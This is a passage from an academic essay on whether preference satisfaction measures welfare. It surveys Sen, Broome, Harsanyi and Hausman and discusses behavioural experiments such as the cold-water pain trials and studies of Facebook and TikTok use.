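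But a stipulated definition of "welfare" should still respect how people already used the word. Greaves argues that hers does, because the utilities come from judgements about which gambles are better for someone, so differences in utility reflect how much a change matters. A scale based on how fast certain neurons fire might not reflect this.

Her argument works only if "welfare" did not clearly refer to some other scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several candidates. One is to compare lengths of time. If four years in some state are as good for a person as one year in good health, the state gets a quarter of the value of good health. This method assumes that welfare adds up over time, so it rules out extra years mattering less in a long life. Another is Edgeworth's method of counting the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure. This works only if welfare is pleasure, and it implies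 that people who notice finer differences gain more from the same improvement.

A third method, which the mathematician Franz Alt developed in 1936, is to rank changes directly. Without mentioning gambles, we ask whether going from 0 to 49 would be better for Dora than going from 49 to 100. If the answers are consistent enough, they give us a cardinal scale, and we don't have to assume that welfare is pleasure or that it adds up over time. This seems the most promising method for Sen. If people can reliably make such comparisons without considering how they would gamble, "welfare" may have had a definite scale all along. But if they can compare two changes only by imagining a risk of one against a chance of the other, the method gives us expectational utility again.

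Greaves describes the dispute as "a semantic storm in a teacup". That seems right about a utilitarian who uses the scale 0, 7 and 10 and a prioritarian who takes square roots of 0, 49 and 100. Both would treat Dora first, and they disagree only about whether to call her gain larger. But stipulating what counts as a larger gain can't help us choose between Dora and Eli if we don't yet know how cautious to be about welfare. Someone who prefers the gamble on 0 and 100 to a guaranteed 49 will have different utilities, and may treat Eli first.

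### Comparing people by imagining being them

To add up different people's welfare, we also have to be able to compare it. Many ordinalists believed that our only evidence about a person's welfare is her preferences, which don't show how her welfare compares with anyone else's. Harsanyi tried to solve this problem with *extended preferences*, which are preferences between whole lives, including the personal characteristics of whoever lives them. Someone might prefer living in Eli's circumstances, with Eli's body, tastes and values, to living in Dora's circumstances with hers. Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer who chooses between societies as someone with an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen society.

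If Finn would rather be Eli than Dora, this might be evidence that Eli is better off. But Finn's sister might rather be Dora. These extended preferences can settle who is better off only if people share them.

Harsanyi argued that differences between people's preferences must have causes, such as upbringing or temperament. If we include all these causes in the descriptions of people's lives, he thought, we will find one ranking of those lives that everyone shares.

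Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that a cause of someone's preferences still influences her when it is included among the things she compares. He prefers life as an academic, with an academic's characteristics, to life as a financial adviser, with an adviser's characteristics, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value knowledge so much if he were a financial adviser, but he values it now. An adviser would probably have the opposite preference.

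He shows the formal mistake with an example about addiction. Suppose that the more whisky a woman drank last year, the more she wants this year, relative to bread. Let w₁ be last year's whisky, and let w₂ and b₂ be this year's whisky and bread. These two functions represent her preferences equally well:

w₁w₂ + b₂ and w₂ + b₂/w₁.

The second is the first divided by w₁, so for any given amount of whisky last year, both rank this year's options in the same order. Suppose she has two bottles of whisky and six loaves this year. If she drank one bottle last year, both functions give 8. If she drank three, the first gives 12 and the second gives 4. We can't conclude that last year's drinking made her better or worse off. Last year's whisky is a cause of the preferences that the functions represent, and neither function represents any preference about it.

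The same is true of a function that includes everything that causes people's extended preferences. We could use the same function for everyone, but it would contain a different ranking for each set of causes. It would give Broome's ranking of the two careers and the adviser's, but no ranking that they share.

Broome finds another argument mixed in with this one. If Finn took on all of Eli's characteristics, nothing of Finn's own personality would remain. So living Eli's life would be exactly as good for Finn as it is for Eli, and the same goes for anyone else. If everyone prefers what would be better for them, everyone must have the same extended preferences.

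Broome accepts this argument except for the last step, from what is better to what people prefer. Finn's preferring Eli's life to Dora's can hardly make Eli better off than Dora, as the constitutive view would require. On the evidential view, his preference could at most be a sign that Eli is better off, provided it is rational and well informed. But rational, well-informed people could still disagree, since the academic and the financial adviser may give different weight to knowledge and luxury. Broome is sure that we can compare different people's welfare, but he concludes that such comparisons must rest on something other than preferences.

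## The charge of equivocation, 1977 to 1991

The question of whether utility measures amounts of welfare is worth asking only if people prefer what is better for them. But a woman may prefer nursing her sick neighbour to spending a fortnight by the sea, even though she expects the holiday to do her more good. In 1977 Amartya Sen argued that economists had chosen definitions that made even people like her count as self-interested.

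*Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) starts from Edgeworth's first principle of economics, that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth did not think this was true of people in general. He called the real man of his century "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", and defended the principle only for war and trade, where he thought moral considerations had little force. Sen asks why economists kept assuming something so unrealistic, and gives two explanations.

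One explanation for why economists assumed self-interest is that they were answering an abstract question. In a 1971 textbook, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn discuss the old claim that an economy of self-interested people, guided only by prices, would arrive at an arrangement better than many alternatives. Most people would expect chaos, so Arrow and Hahn think it important to find out whether the claim could be true. They can do this without believing that real people are selfish.

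The other explanation is about definitions. Suppose Ruth gives her Christmas bonus to famine relief, and an economist reasons as follows:

1. Ruth gave the money away when she could have kept it, so she prefers giving it away.
2. Her utility is a number that is higher for whatever she prefers.
3. So she maximised her own utility by giving the money away.
4. So she acted in her own interest.

Lines 1 and 2 apply definitions, and line 3 follows from them. If Ruth had kept the money, the economist could have drawn the same conclusion about keeping it. Sen calls this approach "definitional egoism". He points out that as long as a person's choices are consistent, she will appear to maximise her own utility even if she is "a raving altruist". Line 4 is a claim about Ruth's interests, and nothing in the first three lines supports it.

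The approach has some content, because an economist might find that Ruth's choices conflict. But he would then conclude that she was inconsistent or that her tastes had changed, never that she was unselfish. Sen borrowed the language of taxation to say that Arrow and Hahn's justification amounts to avoiding the issue, while the definition looks more like evasion. The definition is much older than the theory of revealed preference, and Joseph Butler was preaching against it in the 1720s.

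Sen objected that this approach ignores evidence about people's preferences and welfare that doesn't come from their choices, and that it treats a choice as a sign of welfare when the choice may be a compromise between welfare and other considerations.

### Sympathy and commitment

Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, if it makes you sick to know that someone is torturing prisoners, you feel sympathy. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen considered sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because when other people's pain pains you, helping them also helps you.

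Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than another act open to you. The woman who gives up a seaside holiday to nurse her sick neighbour fits this definition, because she expects to be better off by the sea. If worrying about her neighbour would have ruined the holiday, she might have stayed out of sympathy, and nursing might have been the best option for her too. Sen also counted an act as commitment if it happens to be best for the person but she would have done it even if it were not. If two weeks of rain are forecast, the woman may lose nothing by staying, but she still acts from commitment if she would have stayed in sunshine.

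An economist can allow for sympathy by making one person's welfare depend on another's. Each person may still choose whatever is best for herself. Commitment is a bigger problem because it separates what a person chooses from what is best for her. The economist can't tell which motive is at work just by watching a woman nurse her neighbour.

Sen also used his story of the two boys and the two apples to illustrate the distinction. The first boy was angry at getting the small apple, although he said he would have chosen it himself. Sen argued that if he would have chosen it out of sympathy, he lost nothing when his friend took the large one, because he would have enjoyed his friend's pleasure. His anger suggests that he would have acted from commitment. Peacock, in *Introduction*, finds that the example leaves much unclear. For example, the boy may have been angry about his friend's manners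 rather than his own apple.

Sen proposed describing a person with more than one ranking of the same options. One ranking can order them by her welfare, another by her interests apart from any sympathy, and a third by what she would actually choose. Sen also introduced metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. For example, someone who wishes she acted more morally puts a moral ranking above the one she acts on.

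Economists usually give each person a single preference ordering. Sen complained that they expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does. He wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

If each of these rankings is complete and transitive, we can represent each with its own utility function. For the woman with the sick neighbour, the function that represents her choices would assign a higher number to nursing than to the seaside, and the function that represents her welfare would do the reverse. Economists would then need to say which function they meant by "her utility".

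### Broome's complaint about a word

John Broome took up that problem in "Utility", his 1991 essay in *Economics and Philosophy*. He begins with the word's history. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition and said that it "perfectly expresses the meaning of the term in Economy". After Jevons, economists came to use the word for the good that an object produces, so they attributed utility to the wearer of a warm coat, whereas Bentham had attributed it to the coat. They then added a third meaning, the representation of preferences, without giving up the second.

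The third meaning is now the official one. Broome finds it in canonical works such as Debreu's *Theory of Value* and a 1980 book by Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer. Economists rely on it in consumer theory, game theory and general equilibrium theory, none of which requires them to assume that a person's utility is her good.

If economists define "utility" by both of its current meanings, as a representation of a person's preferences and as her good, then she prefers x to y if and only if x is better for her. They would have reached this disputed claim about what is good for people just by deciding how to use a word.

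Broome suggests that something like this may have led some economists to adopt the preference satisfaction theory unwittingly. He observes that welfare economists move "almost without noticing it" between saying that a person prefers one thing to another and saying that she is better off with the first.

Suppose the government offers to match charitable gifts, and Ruth responds by giving away another $100 that she would have spent on herself. She prefers the new situation, so an economist who uses people's preferences to add up the scheme's benefits will record a gain for her as well as for the people she helps. But if she gives out of commitment, the economist has counted her sacrifice as a benefit to her.

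Broome thinks the ambiguity has done much more serious damage in expected utility theory, where it encouraged economists to treat expectational utility as a measure of amounts of good. The ambiguity can also make economists less aware of their own value judgements. In *Why economics needs ethical theory*, Broome (2009) describes economists who base value on people's preferences, hoping to leave such judgements to the people. But basing value on preferences is itself an ethical judgement, and he thinks economists should defend it.

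His remedy is to keep "utility" for the representation of preferences. English already has "good", "well-being", "benefit" and "better for", so we don't need another word for a person's good. When Broome returned to the subject in *Lessons from economics*, his complaint was mainly about philosophers. Few of them had used "utility" for a person's good in 1991, he writes, but many have since picked up the habit. (One early case is Haslett (1990), in *What is Utility?*, which appeared in the same journal a year before Broome's essay. The philosopher D. W. Haslett argued there that a better understanding of utility would give us a better understanding of what is in people's best interests.)

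Broome wants to keep the mathematics but not the word. The theorems of utility theory apply to any relation that satisfies the axioms, so we can replace "Ruth prefers x to y" with "x is better for Ruth than y". He thinks betterness probably satisfies the axioms more closely than people's actual preferences do. We can then prove that a function represents what is better for Ruth, but only if we start from facts about what is better for her. Broome's book *Weighing goods* (1991) applied economists' formal methods to the structure of good.

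### Sen's reply

Sen answered the essay the same year in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology*, and Broome (1991) responded in *A Reply to Sen*. Both went back to Bentham and Mill. Sen also cited Bentham's 1822 note on the word "utility" and later writers on welfare, from Sidgwick and Pigou to the philosophers James Griffin and Derek Parfit.

The word's history can't settle which meaning economists should keep. The utilitarian meaning came first, and readers of Pigou have to know that he used "utility" to mean satisfaction. But a person's good has several other names, while the number that represents her preferences has no other common one. Sen did not adopt Broome's proposal, and in later books he still used "utility" for pleasure, satisfaction or the fulfilment of desire, noting that some people use it for a representation of choice.

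### What would make the inference valid?

An economist whom Broome accuses of confusing two meanings might answer that she had a reason for linking them all along. She wants to get from "Ruth prefers x to y" to "x is better for Ruth than y", and she could appeal to any of these claims:

- *The constitutive premise.* A person's welfare consists in having her preferences satisfied.
- *Informed self-interest.* People rank their options by how good they expect them to be for themselves, and they judge this correctly.
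- *Stipulation.* "Better for Ruth" is a technical term, which means only that Ruth prefers it or would choose it.

Any one of them makes the inference valid. The first two are bridge premises, which could be true or false, while a stipulation only fixes what a word means.

Some economists hold the constitutive premise openly. Harsanyi made a person's own preferences, corrected for factual errors and careless reasoning, the final test of what is good for her. Most economists' views are harder to determine. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden write in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that neoclassical economics uses preference satisfaction as a normative criterion. But an economist could use that criterion because she thinks people usually know what is good for them. Thoma (2020) describes orthodox welfare economists as representing people's interests, and so their welfare,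 by a preference relation derived from their choices. This too is compatible with either premise, since one thing can represent another without constituting it, as a thermometer reading represents a temperature.

Informed self-interest also has open defenders, including the economist David Friedman. His *The Ambiguity of "Utility"* separates the two meanings about as clearly as Broome does. In economics, he says, a utility function describes how you will act, while for Bentham utility was roughly happiness. He then writes, "We expect people to choose what makes them happy", and concludes that the two should be closely correlated. He jokingly acknowledges that cynics and psychologists may object. Friedman doesn't confuse the two meanings, but his conclusion depends on whether people do choose what makes them happy.

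Economists often state this premise only as an assumption of a model, as Arrow and Hahn did. That is enough to work out what could happen in an economy of self-interested people. But an economist who advises a government needs the premise to be true of the people whom the policy will affect. They must be well informed as well as self-interested, since a self-interested person can be misinformed, as Broome was about his toothbrushing.

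### "Welfare" as a technical term

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the third option in 2008. They hold that in standard economics an increase in someone's welfare just means a change to something the person would choose, and that economists should not try to improve people's aims as a therapist might. Broome's charge doesn't apply to an economist who uses "welfare" consistently in this sense, but she still has to give governments a reason to care about it.

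Suppose an economist tells a finance minister that a reform would raise everyone's ophelimity, to use Pareto's word. The minister will ask what that is and why it matters. If the economist says instead that it would raise everyone's *welfare*, the minister probably won't ask, although the economist may mean the same thing.

Many economists don't keep to the technical meaning. In their graduate textbook, Mas-Colell and colleagues explain that welfare analysis evaluates how changes in a consumer's environment affect her well-being. They then count her as worse off after a price change exactly when her utility has fallen, using any utility function that represents her preferences. Students would have little reason to read "well-being" as another technical term. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) surveyed proposals for judging policies when people don't choose as the standard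 theory predicts, and found that most of them equate welfare with well-being.

An economist who does keep to the technical meaning might say that governments should respect people's preferences whether or not doing so is good for them. Broome takes this idea seriously and gives an example in which what people prefer can't be what is better for them.

Broome imagines a river that will soon flood one side of a valley and ruin the farmers there. The farmers on the other side, who are equal in number, will become rich because they will have less competition. The government could prevent the flood with engineering works, and all the farmers would be modestly prosperous after paying for the works through a tax. Ruin is supposed to be so terrible that building the works is clearly better. But every farmer is an optimist who thinks the river will probably flood the other side, so they all oppose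 the works.

To put invented numbers on the example, suppose that ruin is worth 0 to a farmer, modest prosperity 70 and riches 100, and that we value a risk by its average. Each farmer thinks her own side has an 80% chance of escaping the flood.

| | Left-side farmers | Right-side farmers |
|---|---|---|
| With the works | 70 | 70 |
| Without them, by each farmer's own estimate | 80 | 80 |
| Without them, if both sides are equally at risk | 50 | 50 |
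| Without them, if the right side has an 80% risk | 80 | 20 |

Each farmer's preference makes sense given her own estimate, but the two sides' estimates can't both be correct. If we apply a single probability to both sides, their averages without the works add up to 100, so at least one side gets 50 or less and would be better off with the 70. Broome assumes that there is no objective probability of the river going one way, and that none of the farmers is irrational or ill informed. Even so, leaving the river alone can't be better for all of them, although they all prefer it.

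Yet Broome is inclined to think that the government should not build the works, because everybody is against them. A democrat has to accept that the right decision is sometimes not the best one. Broome suspects that these liberal and democratic ideas really attract economists to the preference satisfaction theory. In his view, the ideas support conclusions about what should happen, but not about what is good for people. So an economist could advise the government to respect the farmers' wishes, but she shouldn't add that this would make all of them better off.

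### A fallacy or a missing premise?

An economist who equivocates has no argument once her words keep a single meaning, but one who relies on an unstated premise may have a good argument if she can state and defend the premise. We can often tell which she has done by replacing the ambiguous word with its definition and asking whether she would still have a reason for her conclusion.

Harsanyi's remark about what the name "utility function" shows fails this test. If we call the function "a function that represents preferences between gambles", the name gives us no reason to think that it measures subjective importance. The argument about Ruth's bonus fails in the same way. If we say that she chose the option with the highest number on a scale that records her choices, that gives us no reason to think that she acted in her own interest.

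Friedman's argument does not equivocate, because he separates the two meanings of "utility" and links them with a claim about how people choose. Other economists make the link without using the word "utility". Hicks and Allen move from "on a higher indifference curve" to "better off", and Mas-Colell and colleagues move from a symbol for preference to "at least as good as". The shift that Broome notices in welfare economics is also from "prefers" to "better off", and neither expression is ambiguous in the way that "utility" is.

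The evidence therefore suggests that economists take the basic step from what a person prefers to what is better for her by relying on a premise they seldom defend, more than by equivocating. In his later statement of the charge, Broome allows that they may accept the preference satisfaction theory, or may assume that people base their preferences on their own good. He adds that the ambiguity of "utility" has no doubt encouraged them. That is plausible, since economists who use one word for both the representation of a person's preferences and her good may not notice that they need a premise to connect the two.

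His remedy would therefore help with Harsanyi's remark more than with the textbook. Even if Mas-Colell and colleagues stopped using the word "utility", they would still need a reason to say that a consumer who gets what she prefers is better off. They could defend the premise of informed self-interest with evidence about how well people choose, or the constitutive premise with a philosophical argument about what welfare is. Their calculations are the same under either premise, so a student can't tell from them which one she is relying on.

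## Experiments that compare choice with welfare, 1993 to 2025

If people are self-interested and well informed, what they choose for themselves should be what is best for them. Testing this requires a measure of welfare that doesn't come from people's choices, because otherwise choice and welfare will agree automatically. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took one from Bentham. In a 1997 article with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, he distinguished *decision utility*, which we infer from a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad an experience feels from moment to moment, added up over time.

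Decision utility is another name for representational utility. Experienced utility is close to what Edgeworth wanted to measure with his hedonimeter, and it measures a person's welfare only if her welfare consists in how she feels.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman had already shown that people sometimes choose the worse experience. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students $10 each to put their hands in painfully cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C without telling him. Most students found the warmer water less painful but still unpleasant.

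The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of them (69%) chose the long one, although the short one would have caused them less pain.

During each trial, the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After a minute, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. So the first minute of the long trial was about as painful as the short trial, and it was followed by another half-minute of pain.

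Kahneman and his colleagues explained the choice by how people remember pain. In earlier studies, people's overall judgement of an unpleasant experience was close to an average of its worst and last moments, and its length made little difference. Colonoscopy patients, for example, judged the procedure this way even though it lasted anywhere from 4 to 69 minutes. The rule can be applied to the cold-water trials with simplified numbers, where discomfort stays at 8 for the first minute of both trials and then falls steadily to 6 in the long one.

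| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
| Last moment | 8 | 6 |
| Average of worst and last | 8 | 7 |
| Discomfort added up over each second | 480 | 690 |

The long trial causes more total discomfort but leaves a better memory. This explanation also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the experimenters repeated the study without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

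The last row of the table assumes that we can add amounts of discomfort. But the experiment depends only on the weaker assumption that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) compare to a principle of logic. Someone who doubts that pain has a cardinal scale can still accept this assumption.

No student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and his colleagues therefore rejected the explanation a defender of preferences might give, that the students accepted more pain in return for a better memory. They also believed that a student whose hand had been in the water for 60 seconds would have chosen a dry towel over another 30 seconds in the water, though they didn't test this.

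A better answer is that the students were mistaken about the facts. On average, they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. A defender who counts only informed preferences can say the students would have preferred the short trial if they had remembered both correctly. Someone who counts people's actual preferences can't give that answer.

It is also unclear which preference counts as informed. The students had experienced both trials, and most could say which had lasted longer. Kahneman and his colleagues imagine a doctor who adds a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients will remember the procedure as less unpleasant. Patients who had only heard a description would probably refuse the extra pain, but patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. The experimenters thought there might be no simple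 answer to which preference should have authority.

### Happiness and the other things people want

The students had no good reason to want more pain, but in larger decisions people may have reasons to choose what they expect to make them less happy. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 2,699 people about hypothetical choices. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, Cornell students and a representative sample of American adults.

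One question described two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The rate varied a great deal with the decision, as three of the scenarios put to Cornell students show. (The figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way, and they don't always add up to 100 because of rounding.)

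| First option or second | Chose what they expected to make them happier | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Benjamin and his colleagues included the fruit scenario to check their method, because they expected only enjoyment to matter in it. In the other two scenarios, nearly all the exceptions go in one direction. In every scenario that offered more money, people favoured the money more often when they said what they would choose than when they said what would make them happier.

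The 83% is not a fixed rate at which people pursue happiness, because someone who would give up some happiness for enough money will choose the happier option when the other pays little and the other option when it pays a lot. Some of the Denver patients considered the same choice at three levels of income. Among those whose answers moved consistently towards the money as the income rose, 22% chose the option they expected to make them less happy at one or more levels, compared with an average of 12% at any single level.

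To explain the exceptions, the researchers asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, followed by a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. An increase of one step on the happiness scale was associated with an increase of 0.46 of a step on the choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose.

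Benjamin and his colleagues measure welfare by *subjective well-being*, which is how happy or satisfied with life people say they are or, in this case, expect to be. They don't claim that this is the right measure. A defender of preferences can answer that people also care about other things and know what they are giving up. Only 7% of the students said that choosing against their expected happiness had been a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret it. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that scientists who call such choices mistakes may be misinterpreting what people want.

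This answer shows that people want things besides happiness, but not that they choose what is best for them. A student who takes the practical career because it will give her life a purpose may be better off for it, if purpose is part of a good life. If she takes it to please her parents, she may be giving up some of her own good for theirs, like the woman who stays at home to nurse her neighbour. In both cases she chooses the career she expects to make her less happy, and we can't tell from the survey whether it is also worse for her.

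The choices were also imaginary, and asking the same people both questions seems to have exaggerated the differences. The share who favoured an option differed between the questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, but by 7.4 when different people answered each.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied real choices. They asked Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then paid a random sample $102 to do so, a figure that Bownds (2020) reports in *Effects of social media on well-being*.

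An economist who goes by choices would treat the price a user asks to give up Facebook as its value to her. If Grace asks $100 to give it up for four weeks, the economist would record a $100 benefit from the free service and conclude that she would lose by leaving. But the experiment found that leaving Facebook raised people's reported well-being, which suggests that people like Grace gain. Those who left spent more time watching television alone, and also more time with family and friends.

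One explanation is that users want some things from Facebook that don't make them feel better. People who left it knew less about the news, and Grace may care about being informed even if the news depresses her. A defender of preferences can say that the price included this benefit, which the survey didn't measure.

The other explanation is that Grace didn't know what life without Facebook would be like. The experiment gives this some support, because users valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. The price they asked fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Allcott and his colleagues concluded that the usual methods may overstate how much consumers benefit.

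After a 14% fall, Grace would still ask for $86. If she cared only about her well-being and had learned that she was better off without Facebook, she should have been willing to leave for nothing. So either she wants something from Facebook besides well-being, or she didn't learn enough in four weeks. Her price may have fallen because she corrected a mistake about what Facebook does for her, or just because she lost the habit of using it. In the second case her preference has changed, and we have no obvious reason to trust the new one more than the old one.

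Some economists would measure welfare by happiness when people's choices conflict with their reports of happiness. *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (Hausman 2010) argues against this. Hausman thinks "happiness" is too ambiguous, and the objections to identifying it with welfare too serious, for it to replace preference satisfaction as economists' measure. He also rejects Kahneman's idea that welfare is a sum of momentary pleasures. He thinks preference satisfaction is an imperfect measure of welfare but a better one than happiness, although he doesn't believe that welfare consists in satisfying preferences.

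### Products that users would prefer not to exist

Grace left Facebook while most of her friends presumably stayed, which may be very different from living in a world where nobody uses it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) compared how people value these two situations for TikTok and Instagram, in experiments where the answers could have real consequences. More than 1,000 American college students took part, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists.

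On average, students would pay $55 to use TikTok for four weeks, but only $39 if it had fewer other users, according to a summary by The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. But many of them would have preferred a world without the platform. Bursztyn and his colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

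The example of a student called Priya shows how one person can have both preferences. The $55 is the average from the experiment, and I made up the $20.

| | Value to Priya, compared with now |
|---|---|
| Her friends use TikTok and so does she (now) | $0 |
| Her friends use TikTok and she doesn't | −$55 |
| Nobody uses TikTok | +$20 |

Priya would pay up to $55 to keep her TikTok account, because losing it would leave her out of what her friends are doing. She would also pay up to $20 for TikTok to disappear for everyone. The standard method compares keeping her account with losing it while her friends keep theirs, so it records a benefit of $5,500 for a hundred students like her. Compared with having no TikTok at all, they are $2,000 worse off. In the actual experiments, the platforms also appeared beneficial under the standard method and harmful once the researchers counted the effects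 on people who don't use them.

This result is less of a threat to preference satisfaction theories than it seems, because both figures come from preferences rather than from a measure of happiness. A defender can say that TikTok makes Priya worse off because she prefers a world without it. The economist who records $5,500 is wrong to assume that her choice reveals how she compares a world that has TikTok with one that doesn't, since she has never had to choose between the two.

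Bursztyn and his colleagues still need a bridge premise to call the result a loss of welfare. If Priya wants TikTok to disappear because it makes her anxious, its disappearance would probably be good for her. But if she enjoys TikTok and wants it gone because she thinks it harms younger children, her $20 would measure something she wants for them.

### Dropping the choices that conflict

One of economists' two main responses to evidence that people choose inconsistently or by mistake is to keep choice as the standard of welfare but use only comparisons on which a person's choices agree. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed this in 2009. They first identify *ancillary conditions*, which are features of a situation that may affect what someone chooses but have no bearing on her welfare. As Fumagalli explains, one option is then *unambiguously* better for her than another if she never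 chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose Omar eats in a canteen that serves soup, curry and pie, and each day the staff put a different dish at the front of the counter. The table shows which dish he takes each day.

| Dishes available | Soup at the front | Curry at the front | Pie at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and curry | Soup | Curry | |
| Soup and pie | Soup | | Soup |
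| Curry and pie | | Curry | Curry |
| All three | Soup | Curry | Soup |

The position of the dishes is an ancillary condition, since it doesn't change the food. Omar never takes pie when he could have soup or curry, so both are unambiguously better for him than pie. But when soup and curry are both available, he sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't determine which of the two is better for him.

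The criterion leaves soup and curry unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good for Omar. If they were equally good, adding a free bread roll to the curry should make it better than the soup. But Omar might still take the soup whenever it is at the front, and then the criterion wouldn't rank the curry with the roll above the soup either. Because the ranking is incomplete, no ordinary utility function can represent it. A function would have to give soup a higher number than curry, a lower one or the same one, and Omar's choices don't justify any of the three.

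Bernheim also allows economists to set aside demonstrable mistakes. If Omar once takes the pie because he thinks it is vegetarian, although the menu clearly lists it as beef, counting that choice would make the comparison between pie and curry indeterminate. An economist can ignore the choice if Omar's beliefs about his options conflicted with information he had and he would have chosen differently without the error.

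We can apply the same method to Grace, who asked $100 to leave Facebook before she had tried leaving and $86 afterwards. She would refuse $90 before the four weeks and accept it after them. If we treat her recent experience as an ancillary condition, Facebook is unambiguously better for her than any sum below $86 and unambiguously worse than any sum above $100. Between those sums the comparison is indeterminate. Fumagalli recommends ranges like this when people's willingness to pay depends on how the choice is presented.

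The cold-water experiment is a harder case. Suppose Kahneman and his colleagues are right that a student would take the towel after 60 seconds, but would later choose to repeat the long trial. If we treat the timing of the choice as an ancillary condition, we can't use the criterion to conclude that the 30 extra seconds of pain are bad for him. To conclude that, we have to count his later choice as a mistake because he misremembered how much each trial hurt.

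Bernheim concedes that his approach may not settle much when people's choices are very inconsistent. Dropping conflicting choices removes some errors, but it doesn't separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. If a woman would nurse her sick neighbour rather than go to the seaside under every ancillary condition, her choices are perfectly consistent, and the criterion implies that nursing is unambiguously better for her, even if she thinks the holiday would do her more good.

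### Is there a rational agent inside?

Other economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have if she made no errors. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, appealed in 2003 to what people would prefer if they had complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. For Omar, this means asking which dish he would take if its position did not affect his choice.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this question may have no answer. They argue that the method treats a person as if she had a perfectly rational agent inside her, with consistent preferences that errors prevent her from acting on. They see no general reason to think that such agents exist. When Omar takes whichever dish is at the front, he may have no settled preference between soup and curry, rather than a hidden preference for soup that he fails to act on. Removing the influence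 of position would then leave him no basis for choosing.

If the preferences are only hypothetical, as an economist could reply, it is less clear why they matter to the actual person. Someone who could think without limit might be so different from Omar that we could learn little from her preferences about what is good for him.

Fumagalli defends informed preferences against this objection. He agrees that some versions of the theory presuppose that people have consistent preferences beneath their errors, but he argues that informed versions needn't. They require preferences to fit accurate information and to be reasonably consistent, however those preferences arose. We can check whether Omar has read the menu and whether his choices form a cycle without assuming that he has consistent preferences beneath his errors. Fumagalli's example is Bernheim and Rangel's method, which doesn't assume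 that Omar has a complete ranking to uncover. Bernheim says that people often combine the many aspects of an experience only when they have to choose.

Fumagalli argues that people tend to do better when they satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences, in reply to the worry that such preferences have too little to do with welfare. Someone with false beliefs may fail to reach her own goals, and someone with circular preferences can lose money by trading. He also points to experiments in which people who had made circular choices were willing to revise them once they noticed.

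I think the first part of his reply succeeds. Economists can say that Omar's choice of beef pie was a mistake without believing in an inner rational agent. But he succeeds by claiming less than the method was supposed to deliver. His reply gives us a reason to rank soup and curry above pie, but it doesn't rank soup against curry if Omar has no settled preference between them.

The second part gives less support to the constitutive view. If we should trust informed preferences because people who satisfy them tend to do better, then "doing better" must mean something other than satisfying informed preferences, or the claim is true by definition. Given some other meaning, Fumagalli's observation is a good reason to treat informed preferences as evidence of welfare, but someone who rejects the constitutive view can accept that too.

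## Why total preferences cannot define welfare

Better information would have kept Omar from choosing the beef pie, but it wouldn't change the mind of the woman who nurses her sick neighbour. Hausman thinks that cases like hers follow from what economists mean by "preference". We can set out his argument in five steps:

1. Given what a person believes and which options are open to her, her preferences determine what she chooses.
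2. So her preferences must reflect everything else that she finds relevant to the choice.
3. People find other people's good, causes and duties relevant, as well as their own good.
4. So a person can prefer x to y when x is no better for her than y, without making a mistake about either.
5. So her welfare doesn't consist in the satisfaction of her preferences.

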